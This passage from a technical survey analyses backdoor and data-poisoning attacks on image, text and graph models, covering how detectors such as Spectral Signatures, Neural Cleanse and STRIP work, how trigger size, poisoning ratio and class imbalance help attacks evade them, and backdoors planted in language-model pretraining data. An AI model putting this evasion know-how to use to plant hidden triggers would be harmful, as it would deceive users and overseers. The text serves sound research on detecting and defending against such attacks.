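| 0.0001 | 6.3 | 0.035 | 0.038 |

Poisoned inputs also differ from the target class because they came from another class, whose centre is 3 standard deviations away. This difference adds only 9π to the variance, or 0.09 in the top row.

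On raw CIFAR-10 pictures, with 3,072 colour values, the threshold for 5,000 examples would be about 0.78. The linear attack is far above this threshold, and the feature-learning attack is below it even at π = 0.01. This comparison favours the defender, since it assumes they know how clean data vary in each direction and can rescale the pictures accordingly. The change in exponent that lets the attacker use a weaker trigger therefore also makes the attack harder to find in the raw inputs.

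However, defenders usually run the test on features that the network has learned, where the poison may stand out more. Seddik and Seddik's model allows an exact comparison. Its learned feature is (uᵀx)², the square of the input's position along the trigger direction. On clean inputs this square has a variance of 2, and a strong trigger raises its average by α². Relative to the background, the poison therefore adds

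$$\frac{\pi(\alpha^2)^2}{2} = \frac{\pi\alpha^4}{2}.$$

In the limit of small π, a successful attack keeps πα⁴ at about 12.6, so the added variance is again about 6.3 for every poisoning ratio. In this model, a defender who tests the right feature therefore loses no detection power when the attacker poisons less of the data.

The model is simpler than a real network. It has unlimited data, whereas a real class might have 5,000 pictures, and 0.01% of that is half a picture. A real network also has many features, and an attack can succeed without producing a clearly separate group. On balanced CIFAR-10 data, Lin and colleagues found that Spectral Signatures caught 93% of the samples poisoned with a standard patch, but only 46% of those poisoned by ISSBA, an attack whose trigger differs from picture to picture, and 12% of those poisoned by Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The method also wrongly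 removed between 4% and 9% of the clean samples in these tests.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who downloads a finished model may have no training data to inspect. Neural Cleanse, one of the first methods for this situation, tries to work out the trigger from the model itself. For each possible target class, it searches for one pattern that makes the model assign most pictures from all the other classes to that class. The search combines a pattern *v* with a mask *m*, which gives the pattern's opacity at each pixel:

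$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,v.$$

Neural Cleanse adjusts the mask and the pattern to raise the model's average probability for the target class, with a penalty λ on the sum of the mask's values. The penalty favours patterns that cover little of the picture. If the class "bird" has no backdoor, the pattern usually has to cover much of the picture to make the model classify frogs, ships and horses as birds. If it has a backdoor, a much smaller mask is enough, because the attacker's trigger already causes this misclassification. A solid patch of 3 by 3 pixels, for example, has a mask sum of 9. Neural Cleanse compares the mask sums across all classes and flags any class whose mask is unusually small.

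Shrinking the trigger therefore makes the anomaly larger, as long as the backdoor still works. The poison count affects the calculation only through how well the model has learned the rule. The best way to escape detection would be to use a trigger whose smallest effective mask is about as large as an honest class's, but such a trigger is likely to be conspicuous in the training data. For example, a cartoon blended over a whole CIFAR-10 picture at an opacity of 0.2 has a mask sum of about 205.

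A very faint pattern covering the whole picture may not escape detection, because low opacities add up to a small sum. Xiang and colleagues tested a chessboard pattern that changed every second pixel by about 0.5% of its full range, too little for people to see. On a picture of average brightness, a mask could reproduce this pattern with a sum of roughly 5, less than the sum for the small solid patch. When the attacker had poisoned pictures from all nine non-target classes, Neural Cleanse found this backdoor every time.

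It did much worse when the attacker used only one source class. Xiang and colleagues trained 25 CIFAR-10 models for each row of this table and gave the detectors 1,000 clean images:

| Backdoor | Correct result, Neural Cleanse | Correct result, search by pairs of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Four altered pixels, one source class | 36% | 92% |
| Faint chessboard, one source class | 16% | 92% |
| Faint chessboard, nine source classes | 100% | 100% |
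| None | 84% | 100% |

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger works on every class. If the trigger only makes the model label cars as trucks, the smallest pattern that makes it label images from every class as trucks may be as large as in a clean model, so Neural Cleanse could miss the backdoor. The default version also wrongly flagged 16% of the clean models.

Xiang and colleagues' own method, shown in the last column, searches each pair of source and target classes separately. Starting from zero, it gradually adjusts a single perturbation until the model gives 80% of the source images the target label, then records the perturbation's size. To judge whether the smallest perturbation is abnormal, it leaves out the K − 1 smallest ones (for K classes), since those could all belong to one attack, and estimates the normal range from the rest. The method needs 90 searches for ten classes and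 999,000 for a thousand, whereas Neural Cleanse needs one per class.

Limiting the trigger to one source class makes the backdoor less useful and does not reduce the number of poisoned images. The attacks on a single class used 1,000 poisoned images, and those on nine classes used 900. The restriction is also unreliable, because many of the models assigned pictures with the trigger from unpoisoned classes to the target class too. A defender therefore has a chance of finding the backdoor through one of those classes. Enlarging an otherwise invisible trigger did not reliably prevent detection either, because a much smaller perturbation with a similar pattern could still activate the backdoor.

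### When more poison is easier to remove

If detection depended only on the amount of poison, the ASR after a defence would always be highest at a small poisoning ratio. Wu and colleagues tested this in BackdoorBench by running 12 attacks against 16 defences at poisoning ratios of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The full benchmark covers four image datasets and four network architectures in 11,492 evaluations. Their closer analysis of the poisoning ratio uses CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18.

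The ASR after the defence usually rose with the poisoning ratio for Spectral Signatures and several other defences that separate suspicious samples from the rest. Wu and colleagues explain that the filter misses more poisoned samples when there are more of them. A small attack may lose a smaller share of its samples and still fail, because its success depends on how many are left. Wu and colleagues judged Spectral Signatures ineffective across their whole benchmark. The method did much better against a simple patch in He and colleagues' tests, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that it works well on some attacks and poorly on others.

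With other defences, the attack success rate often rose and then fell, sometimes sharply, as the share of poisoned data increased. Some of these defences fine-tune the finished model on clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Before fine-tuning, a model trained with 5% poison classified the clean data with 99% accuracy, so fine-tuning had little to correct. With 10% poison, the accuracy was 92%, and fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity much more. Wu and colleagues believe this is why fine-tuning also removed more of the backdoor.

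Another defence, adversarial neuron pruning, removes the neurons that react most strongly to small changes in their weights. Against SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a faint pattern over the whole picture, it removed 328 neurons at a 5% poisoning rate and 466 at 10%. The larger attack had made more of the backdoor's neurons sensitive to such changes.

The sharpest reversal was for Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates samples whose loss falls unusually fast early in training and then makes the model unlearn them. Against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, it isolated 500 samples in each run. All 500 carried the trigger at 10% poison, but none did at 5%, so unlearning them could not remove the backdoor at the lower rate.

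These last two attacks poison only the target class. If the ratios are shares of the whole training set, poisoning 10% means poisoning every picture in that class, which leaves the model no clean pictures with the target label to train on. The sudden change may be due more to the lack of clean pictures than to the doubling of the poison. It is good evidence against always using more poison, but of little use for judging attacks with 50 or 500 samples.

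### Triggers that are too reliable

Detectors that check inputs during use rely on a working trigger overriding everything else in the input. STRIP, for example, disturbs each input repeatedly and measures how much the predictions vary. The model may give several different labels to disturbed copies of an ordinary frog picture, but it tends to keep giving the target label if the picture contains a trigger. An attacker can avoid this check with a trigger that fails under small disturbances, but such a trigger is less reliable, especially when it has to work through a camera.

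Lin and colleagues apply the same idea to training data. Their method, Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP), first trains a model on the suspect data. It then adds random noise to each image three times, records the largest change in any class probability each time, and averages the three results to get a score. A low score means the prediction is suspiciously stable. The defender computes the scores of 100 clean images and treats any score below roughly their 5th percentile as suspicious.

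In theory, this wrongly flags at most about 6% of clean images, provided the clean images used for calibration are comparable to those being inspected. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, RPP wrongly flagged between 5.9% and 29.6% of clean images. One likely reason is that the model was trained on the images being inspected, so its predictions on them are more stable than on the calibration images.

#### Eighteen poisoned pictures

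The main reason for RPP is class imbalance, where some labels have far more examples than others. Lin and colleagues removed examples of nine of the ten MNIST digits until the largest class was up to 200 times the size of each of the others. The attacker put the trigger on pictures from the small classes and labelled them as the large class. At the most extreme imbalance, poisoning 0.3% of the data, or 18 pictures, gave an ASR above 95%. The same share of the full dataset would be 180 pictures.

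The model already tends to choose the large class when it is uncertain, so the trigger has less work to do. With 0.3% poison in every case, imbalance also reduced the trigger strength that the attacker needed, measured here as the length of the change to the picture:

| Trigger strength | ASR, balanced | ASR, imbalance of 100 to 1 | ASR, imbalance of 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14% | 23% | 36% |
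| 2 | 34% | 40% | 49% |
| 3 | 36% | 52% | 68% |
| 4 | 39% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Class imbalance also helps to hide the poison. In balanced CIFAR-10, 0.3% of the data is 150 pictures, or 2.9% of those with the target label. If the other nine classes shrink to 25 pictures each, 0.3% of the data is about 16 pictures, or 0.3% of those with the target label. At Δ = 10, the variance formula shows that the variance added by the poison falls from 2.8 times the background to 0.3 times. In Lin and colleagues' tests of a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, an imbalance of 200 to 1 cut the share of poisoned samples that Spectral Signatures found from 93% to 0.1%. For STRIP, which they ran on the training data, the share fell from 98.5% to 18.6%. RPP still found 83%, but wrongly flagged 14% of clean samples.

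#### The detection radius

Lin and colleagues also claim a guarantee. They state that RPP is certain to detect a poisoned sample if the trigger δ is large enough:

$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)\right).$$

Here σ is the strength of the added noise, *p* is the model's probability for the target class when the trigger is present, and p̄ₜ is an upper limit on how often noisy pictures without the trigger receive the target label. The number ζ is an upper limit on the poisoned sample's score, which they estimate from the detection threshold. With σ = 1, *p* = 0.99 and p̄ₜ = 0.1, a ζ of 0.5 gives a radius of 1.26. Their typical threshold is about 0.5 for balanced data but around 0.001 for extremely imbalanced data, which would increase the radius to 3.6.

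Their proof appears to establish the converse of the theorem. It assumes a score of at most ζ and concludes that the trigger must be at least as large as the radius. This would show that RPP detects no trigger inside the radius, but not that it detects every trigger outside it. The measured detection rates do not depend on the proof, but they are not certified.

Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker gains little by staying inside the radius, because small triggers rarely work. They kept trigger strength below 0.8 on MNIST and again poisoned 0.3% of the data. Across nine attacks and three levels of imbalance, the ASR ranged from 13.8% to 55.1%, and they write that a defence is unnecessary below 50%. That threshold is too high, since an attacker who can try several inputs may need only one success. The 0.8 limit is also not a sharp boundary, since even a strength of 6 gave an ASR of only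 52% on balanced data. The low success of small triggers therefore mainly reflects the usual trade-off between trigger strength and the amount of poison.

An attacker can make small triggers work again by poisoning more samples, though this makes the attack much larger in other respects. On CIFAR-10, raising the poisoning ratio to 10% restored an ASR above 90% with a trigger strength below 0.8. RPP found 99.7% of the poisoned samples in balanced data, but only 46.5% at an imbalance of 200 to 1.

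### Text models

The variance formula also applies to representations of text. The defender of a text classifier can again examine one label at a time, but pretraining text has no labels, so the poison is a share of the whole corpus. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model were about 1.6 in a million. The representations of those documents would have to lie about 250 standard deviations from the average to add even 0.1 times the background variance.

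Checking documents one at a time is more promising, because the result doesn't depend on how rare the poison is. A long run of random tokens is very unpredictable to a language model, so a filter for unpredictable text would probably catch many of the gibberish documents. Many false alarms would be acceptable, since removing the least predictable 0.1% of that corpus would still leave almost all of the text. The filter would be much less useful against Hu and colleagues' documents, which described the backdoor in ordinary prose. Inspecting suspicious data on its own can also miss a backdoor like the one in Clarke and colleagues' number lists, which took effect only after they mixed the lists with clean data.

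Reconstructing a trigger is harder for text than for images. Neural Cleanse can change a pixel slightly and measure whether the target class becomes more likely, but a token is either present or absent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible triggers of three tokens. The defender of a chatbot also has no short list of target classes to try, because the hidden behaviour could be almost anything.

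When the model is in use, the defender can paraphrase an input to remove a trigger without knowing what the trigger is. Paraphrasing cut the ASR of Zhao and colleagues' attack by more than half, but it also considerably reduced clean accuracy. A shorter trigger would not necessarily be more likely to survive paraphrasing.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their attacker trains the model and hands it to the victim, like the outside firm in Gu and colleagues' scenario.

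One backdoor construction works for any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, and changes the output if it does. If forging a signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible, a defender who can only query the model cannot find an input on which it differs from the original. A defender who can read the model's code might still notice the extra component.

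The other construction stays undetectable even to a defender who sees all the parameters and the training data, but it works only for restricted kinds of model. In the main example, training adjusts only the weights on a set of fixed random features. The attacker follows the training procedure but secretly draws the features from a different distribution. A defender would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable to tell this distribution from the honest one.

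An attacker who can only add data cannot do either of these things directly. The victim writes the code and draws the random numbers, so ordinary training has to create the backdoor from the poisoned samples. Training is unlikely to produce a model that can verify digital signatures from a few hundred examples. The defender can also look for the poisoned samples in the training set, whereas the attacker in the theorem never has to alter the data. The theorem therefore leaves open whether data poisoning alone can produce an undetectable backdoor. Seddik and Seddik also note that it does not quantify the tradeoff between the poisoning ratio and the trigger strength, so an attacker cannot use it to work out how small an attack would have to be.

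## How much of a graph must be changed to plant a backdoor?

Poisoning graphs involves more choices than poisoning images. Besides the number of samples to poison, the attacker chooses how many nodes the trigger has, how densely to link them, and how to connect them to the rest of the graph. Triggers of only a few nodes have worked in many experiments. The poisoning ratios reported for these triggers range from 1% to 100%, but their denominators differ so much that the ratios are hard to interpret without knowing what each is a percentage of.

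### Replacing nodes or adding them

Zhang and colleagues' attack on graph classification rewires the edges among a few nodes already in the graph and leaves their links to other nodes unchanged. In a molecule, this would mean rearranging the bonds within a small group of atoms.

An attacker can instead add nodes. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) generates a small subgraph and connects it to a randomly chosen part of the original graph, which otherwise stays intact. Attacks on node classification often add nodes too. In a social network, the attacker would create a few fake accounts, link them to one another, and link at least one to the account they want the model to misclassify.

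The attack budget for a graph has up to four parts: the number of poisoned graphs or nodes, the number of nodes in each trigger, the trigger's edge density, and the number of attachment edges that join it to the original graph. An attack that rewires existing nodes needs no attachment edges. If nodes carry features, such as the words in a paper's abstract, the attacker may also be able to set the trigger nodes' features.

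### How the trigger reaches the prediction

A trigger affects the prediction through message passing, the repeated combining of each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. Each layer of the network does one round. Real networks also multiply by learned weights, but a plain average shows how a trigger spreads:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|N(v)|+1}\left(h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\right).$$

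Here *N(v)* is the set of neighbours of node *v*, and *h* starts out as the node's features.

Suppose that *v* has four neighbours, and that one feature is 1 on every trigger node and 0 everywhere else. The attacker links all *t* trigger nodes to one another and connects one of them to *v*. In the first layer, *v* averages six values, one of which comes from the trigger, so its own value becomes 1/6. Meanwhile, the trigger node next to *v* averages *t* ones and a single zero. After the second layer, *v* has the value

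$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{1}{6} + \frac{t}{t+1}\right).$$

This value is 0.11 for one trigger node, 0.15 for three and 0.17 for five. It cannot exceed 0.19, however many nodes the attacker adds, because they all act on *v* through the same edge. Connecting three of the five trigger nodes to *v* would raise the value to 0.36. If *v* had a hundred neighbours instead of four, a five-node trigger with one attachment edge would give 0.008. In this simple model, once the trigger has a few nodes, its attachment edges and node features matter more than its size. The model also implies that well-connected nodes are hard to influence.

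Distance also limits a trigger's effect. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) points out that in a network with *K* layers, a node can influence only nodes within *K* steps of it. With two layers, a trigger three steps from *v* has no effect on it.

In graph classification, the network also pools the values of all the nodes into a single list of numbers for the whole graph, so the trigger nodes contribute to it directly. If the network averages the values, a trigger's influence depends on its share of the nodes, which is one reason to state trigger size as a percentage of the graph.

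### A budget for 1,000 graphs

Suppose a training set has 1,000 graphs of 30 nodes each. The attacker poisons 5% of the graphs (50) with a trigger that covers 20% of the nodes (6 per graph). Six nodes form 15 pairs, so at a density of 0.8 each trigger has about 12 edges.

The attacker usually changes fewer than 15 edges, because some pairs already match the trigger. If half of all pairs in the original graph have an edge, the attacker changes 7.5 of the 15 pairs on average. If a tenth do, the average is about 11. A graph of 30 nodes has 435 pairs, so a trigger covering 20% of the nodes includes only 3.4% of the possible edges. Over the whole training set, the attacker has rewired 300 of 30,000 nodes, or 1%.

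If the attacker added the six nodes instead, each poisoned graph would grow to 36 nodes. With one attachment edge, it would gain about 13 edges and lose none.

### A fixed random subgraph

The percentages in this example are the default settings of Zhang and colleagues, who tested their attack on graphs of Bitcoin transactions, Twitter users and scientific collaborations (the COLLAB dataset). Because the graphs differ in size, the same percentages produce triggers of quite different sizes. The table lists the sizes calculated from their settings alongside their measured results. Each percentage in the table is the share of graphs from other classes that received the target label.

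| Dataset | Poisoned graphs | Trigger nodes | Trigger edges (about) | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger added | Backdoored model, trigger added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 22 of 438 | 3 | 2 | 40% | 51% | 78% |
| Twitter | 49 of 987 | 13 | 62 | 19% | 24% | 82% |
| COLLAB | 166 of 3,321 | 15 | 84 | 25% | 52% | 75% |

The last column is the usual attack success rate, which overstates the effect of the poisoning. On COLLAB, adding the trigger to a test graph made even a clean model choose the target label 52% of the time, so poisoning 166 graphs added only 23 percentage points. Poisoning added 27 points on Bitcoin and 58 on Twitter, and only the Twitter result shows a strong backdoor.

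The attack success rate rose with trigger size, density and poisoning ratio on all three datasets. On Twitter, enlarging the trigger from 20% to 30% of the average graph raised the success rate from 82% to about 90%. The trigger grows from 13 nodes to 19, but the number of node pairs the attacker has to set more than doubles, from 78 to 171. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) also describes this attack as heavily dependent on trigger size.

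The model does not seem to learn the exact pattern. When Zhang and colleagues drew a new random subgraph of the same size and density for every Twitter graph, the attack success rate was 81%, almost the same as with a fixed trigger. The model probably learns to recognize that some part of the graph has an unusual structure. This would also explain why the trigger worked less well when they generated it with methods that imitate natural networks. In another test, they thinned out the Twitter graphs and used a trigger of density 0.3. Among graphs of similar density, the attack was weakest when the graphs' density was also 0.3. Text triggers also work less well when the trigger word is common in clean texts.

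The trigger's placement could matter as much as its size. On Twitter, putting the trigger on randomly chosen nodes gave 82%, compared with 28% on the most densely linked group of nodes, presumably because a dense trigger changes little where the graph is already dense. Placement made hardly any difference on the other two datasets.

### Triggers fitted to each input

Xi and colleagues' attack, GTA, generates a different trigger for each graph. A small neural network takes as input the part of the graph that the trigger will replace, and outputs the edges among the trigger nodes and the nodes' features. When the task is to classify whole graphs, the attack also searches for the part that most resembles the trigger, so that it changes as few edges as possible.

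This made small triggers more effective. Xi and colleagues varied the trigger from two to six nodes on whole graphs, including molecules with 16 to 19 atoms on average. Larger triggers always worked better, but GTA depended less on size than two simpler versions that used one trigger for every graph. The difference was larger in node classification:

| Network | Nodes | Complete subgraph, same features on every node | One optimised trigger for all inputs | GTA |
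|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin transactions | 5,664 | 52% | 69% | 90% |
| Facebook pages | 12,539 | 43% | 60% | 69% |

In these two networks, the attack success rate rose and then fell slightly as the trigger grew from three to 15 nodes. Xi and colleagues wanted the trigger to change the prediction for every unlabelled node within reach, and they suggest that the number of such nodes grows faster than the trigger's influence. On the Bitcoin network, letting the attacker alter 50% of each trigger node's features instead of 1% raised the success rate by 15 points. Larger triggers helped when the attacker could alter 50% of the features, but could make the attack worse when the limit was 1%.

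Xi and colleagues assume that the attacker alters a pre-trained model and then publishes it. The 0.2%, 1% and 5% in their GTA results are the share of the victim's task data that the attacker has for preparing the attack, not the share that must be poisoned. With 1% of one set of 2,000 molecules, or 20 molecules, GTA reached a 98% success rate. A poisoner who has to rely on the victim's own training would probably need more. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* reports results for an attacker who only poisons data. GTA's success rate there ranged from 37% to 95% depending on the number of poisoned nodes, and a random subgraph's ranged from 0.1% to 86%.

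A change to a graph also has to correspond to something the attacker can do in the world. An altered molecular graph, for example, may describe a molecule that nobody can make. Xi and colleagues worked with graphs of the calls between functions in Android apps, and allowed only changes that left the app working, such as adding calls that do nothing. When the attacker could change only the links, this restriction lowered the attack's success rate slightly, from 97% to 94%.

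### Several triggers at once

Khan and colleagues plant several backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and target class. Their main tests use CIFAR-10 pictures converted into graphs that average 118 nodes, where each node is a small region of similar pixels. By default, they use three triggers of about 24 nodes, with a density of 0.8 and one attachment edge.

With these settings, all three triggers worked more than 99.8% of the time. Khan and colleagues then varied one setting at a time:

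| Setting | Range | Lowest ASR of any trigger | Clean accuracy (52.6% without poison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning ratio | 1% to 30% | 99.7% | 52.0% at 1%, 41.2% at 30% |
| Trigger size, share of average graph | 2% to 30% | 99.0% | 51.6% to 52.2% |
| Edge density | 20% to 100% | 99.7% | 51.3% to 52.0% |
| Attachment edges | 1 to 5 | 99.9% | 51.5% to 51.8% |

A trigger of 2% is only two or three nodes. The attack almost never failed, so the experiment cannot show the minimum for any of these settings. Extra attachment edges unsurprisingly made no difference, because the trigger nodes enter the pooled result for the whole graph however many edges attach them.

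The poisoning ratio is larger than it looks. It applies to every class except the target, and separately to each trigger. The graph version of CIFAR-10 has 45,000 training graphs, or about 4,500 in each of the ten classes. At a ratio of 5%, the number of poisoned graphs is about

$$3 \times 9 \times 0.05 \times 4{,}500 = 6{,}075,$$

which equals 13.5% of the training set. Even the 1% setting means about 1,215 poisoned graphs, or 2.7%. With ten triggers at 5%, the number rises to about 20,000, or 45%. All ten backdoors still worked, but clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

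The attack may have succeeded easily on CIFAR-10 more because of the trigger's features than its structure. Khan and colleagues gave the trigger nodes random features, which probably look unlike those of real image regions. Nodes in the Reddit discussion graphs have no features, so they used each node's number of links instead, and the trigger's structure became critical. Triggers covering 20% of the average graph worked best at densities of 2% to 10%, while triggers covering 5% needed densities of 10% to 20%. Multiplying trigger size by density gives between 1.5 and 8 links from each trigger node to other trigger nodes in both cases, so the attacker may need to hit a certain range of links per node.

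The best combination on this dataset was a trigger size of 10% and a density of 20%. For an average graph of 391 nodes and 457 edges, the trigger has about 39 nodes and 150 edges. It adds about a third as many edges as the graph already had, a far bigger change than two or three extra nodes in a CIFAR-10 graph.

Adding nodes can also keep multiple triggers from interfering with one another. On graphs made from MNIST digits, planting three triggers by rewiring cut clean accuracy from 91% to 18%, and one trigger worked only 2.5% of the time. With added nodes, clean accuracy stayed at 90.5% and every trigger worked. On CIFAR-10, however, rewiring did almost as well as adding nodes.

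### Small triggers in one large network

In the Cora citation network, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, and the model predicts each paper's subject. An attacker who poisons such a network may not know how the victim will train on it. The victim might train on labels as usual, learn from unlabelled nodes by comparing altered versions of the graph (contrastive learning), or adapt an existing model by adding a small learned input (prompt learning). Liu and Li (2025) found in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* that earlier attacks transfer poorly between these methods. On a network of medical papers, triggers from one such attack, GTA, were prepared for ordinary training with labels. They succeeded 89% of the time against a model trained that way, but 32% against a contrastive model and 21% against a prompted one.

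Liu and Li's attack starts with real neighbourhoods of papers from the target class. It picks a few representative ones, optimises them as triggers, and attaches the most similar trigger to each poisoned node. Its success rate on Cora, averaged over all three ways of training, was 96%, compared with 44% to 63% for four earlier attacks.

They varied the size of the triggers from three to seven nodes and found that the success rate levelled off at five nodes. The averaging example levels off similarly, although their attack differs from it in many respects. They also varied the number of triggers from 20 to 100, which had almost no effect, and concluded that 20 are enough. Fewer might be enough, since 20 was the smallest number they tried.

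These 20 triggers are different patterns, and the attacker can attach each one to many nodes, so the number of poisoned nodes can be higher than 20. An attacker who poisoned 50 nodes with five-node triggers, for example, would add 250 nodes to the network, however many patterns they used.

Part of Liu and Li's success rates may also be unrelated to poisoning. Surrounding a paper with five typical papers from another subject might make a clean model misclassify it too, as the trigger did on COLLAB. Measuring this effect would require testing a clean model on nodes with the same triggers attached.

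#### Graph foundation models

A graph foundation model combines a graph neural network with a language model to handle new graphs with little or no extra training. During training, it learns to give each node's neighbourhood and the node's text similar representations. *Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents STAG, a method for attacking this step. The attacker adds trigger nodes with readable text and inserts a phrase into the text of the poisoned node. The attacker also supplies the component that turns text into numbers, and is therefore much stronger than one who can only poison data.

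With that extra access, STAG succeeded at least 93% of the time against three foundation models on Cora, whereas an earlier attack that used only a graph trigger succeeded 32% to 36% of the time. Lin, Gao and colleagues explain that the node's unchanged text pulls its representation back towards the correct class. STAG's graph budget therefore cannot be assessed separately from its control over the text.

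In tests on the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer with triggers of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 nodes, the attack success rate rose with trigger size, and clean accuracy varied by less than 5%. The tests also covered poison rates from 10% to 100%. The attack already worked well at the low end and improved as the rate rose.

Lin, Gao and colleagues define the poisoned nodes as a subset of the labelled ones, but do not state whether the poisoning rates in their experiments are percentages of the training set. If they are, the default rate of 40% on Cora means about 650 poisoned nodes, because the training set contains 60% of the nodes. With the default of eight trigger nodes per poisoned node, the attacker would add about 5,200 nodes to a network of 2,708. Even a rate of 10% would add about 1,300. The researchers describe the low rates as limited budgets, which would be hard to accept if the attacker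 had to add this many nodes.

The 100% rate might be a share of a smaller set, such as the nodes of a single class. If it were a share of the whole training set, no clean nodes would remain, yet the model stayed accurate on clean inputs. By contrast, when Kalra and colleagues poisoned every frame in which the driver accelerated, their model could no longer drive without the trigger.

### Malicious participants

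In federated learning, participants train a shared model without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own graphs, and a server combines the copies. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) studies backdoor attacks on graph neural networks trained this way. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), malicious participants can influence the shared model by poisoning their own graphs.

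The number of malicious participants is also part of the budget. Suppose ten participants each hold 100 of the 1,000 graphs in the earlier example. One attacker could poison 50 graphs, or five attackers could poison ten each. The overall ratio is 5% either way, but the local ratio is 50% for the single attacker and 10% for each of the five.

These attacks would have the same effect under ordinary training on the pooled data. Their effects can differ in federated training, because each participant may adjust its copy of the model many times before the server combines the copies. If the server averages all ten copies equally, a single malicious participant has a tenth of the weight and would have to change its copy a lot to have much effect. Five malicious participants together have half the weight, so each can make a smaller change. An attacker who controls more participants can therefore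 make each one look more normal, but must first gain control of them.

### Five per cent of what?

One graph attack can change far more of the data than another with the same poisoning ratio, so the table compares attacks by their total number of trigger nodes. It includes the hypothetical network from the introduction, which has 10,000 nodes, 1,000 of them labeled. The figure for that network assumes five nodes per trigger.

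| Attack | Stated ratio | Poisoned graphs or nodes | Nodes per trigger | All trigger nodes, relative to the original nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-graph example | 5% of graphs | 50 graphs | 6 | 1%, rewired |
| Khan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5% of each other class, for each of three triggers | about 6,075 graphs | about 24 | about 3%, added |
| Hypothetical network | 5% of labelled nodes | 50 nodes | 5 | 2.5%, added |
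| STAG on Cora, if the total is the training set | 40% of training nodes | about 650 nodes | 8 | about 190%, added |

Converting everything to trigger nodes makes the amounts easier to compare, but the attacks remain hard to compare because a trigger's effects spread differently in each setting. In graph classification, the training graphs are separate, so a trigger in one has no direct effect on the representation of another. In a single large network, a trigger attached to one node also changes the representations of its neighbours, some of which may be clean training examples. How far these changes spread depends on the number of layers in the model and how well connected the poisoned nodes are, so 50 triggers could disturb a few hundred nodes in one network and thousands in another.

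The success rates also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues needed one trigger for every graph they wanted the model to misclassify. In Xi and colleagues' node experiments, one trigger was meant to change the predictions for all unlabelled nodes nearby. A success rate of 69% on Facebook pages could therefore mean many misclassified pages per trigger, while 82% on Twitter means fewer than one misclassified user per trigger.

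## Why are large changes to a graph easier to detect?

The number of trigger nodes measures how much of a graph the attacker has changed, but detection also depends on whether a defender can tell those nodes and their edges from ordinary ones. Larger changes are usually easier to detect because each edit adds a little evidence. The amount depends on how unnatural the edit looks, so a few badly chosen edges can reveal an attack sooner than many that fit in.

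### How evidence accumulates

Suppose a defender suspects a particular group of *k* edges and measures something about each one, such as how similar the two linked nodes are. Let *p* be the probability of a given measurement on an ordinary edge and *q* its probability on an edge the attacker inserted. The logarithm ln(*p*/*q*) is the evidence that the edge is ordinary, and *D* is the average of this evidence over ordinary edges. If the measurements are independent and the defender fixes the rate of false alarms, a standard result known as Stein's lemma gives

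$$P(\text{miss}) \approx e^{-kD}.$$

With *D* = 0.5, this is about 37% for two edits and 0.7% for ten.

The lemma only describes how quickly the chance falls when *k* is large. For a few edits, the false-alarm rate matters a lot. *D* is exactly 0.5 when the measurements follow normal distributions and the average for inserted edges lies one standard deviation from the average for ordinary ones. In that case it is possible to calculate the exact chance of missing the attack:

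| Inserted edges | Approximation | Exact, 5% false alarms | Exact, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 20% |
| 30 | 0.00003% | 0.006% | 0.08% |

The defender must also know which edges to test together. In a network of 169,343 nodes, testing every node's neighborhood with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,700 nodes.

Correlation between the edits can weaken the evidence considerably. If every pair of measurements has a correlation of ρ, *k* edges provide only as much evidence as

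$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten edges are worth fewer than two. But correlation can also help the defender. If ordinary edges vary independently and the attacker's edges are copies of each other, the copying is itself evidence.

An attacker can also make each edit look more ordinary. In the normal-distribution example, *D* is half the square of the shift, so reducing the shift from 1 standard deviation to 0.3 reduces *D* from 0.5 to 0.045. About 110 edges with the smaller shift provide as much evidence as ten with the original shift.

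### What gives an edit away

Many networks show homophily, meaning that linked nodes tend to have similar features or the same label. For example, papers mostly cite papers on related subjects. A trigger node therefore stands out if its features are unrelated to those of its neighbors, even if they would be normal elsewhere in the network.

A trigger can also be detected by its density. The AIDS dataset contains 2,000 molecules with an average of about 16 atoms and 16 bonds, so roughly 14% of the pairs of atoms have a bond. If bonds fell at random, about 14 in 1,000 such graphs would contain a group of four atoms all linked to one another. An attacker who plants such a group in 5% of the graphs adds another 50 per 1,000. If the attacker always uses the same trigger, with the same node features, a search for repeated subgraphs might find it even without measuring how unusual it is.

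False labels can also reveal an attack. A poisoned node keeps its old features and most of its old neighbours, so in a homophilous network its new label tends to be inconsistent with both.

#### Pruning one node's edges

A simple defence is to delete edges between dissimilar nodes. It usually measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two nodes' feature lists:

$$\text{sim}(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

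Take a paper with two ordinary neighbours and one trigger node, where each feature records whether a particular keyword appears:

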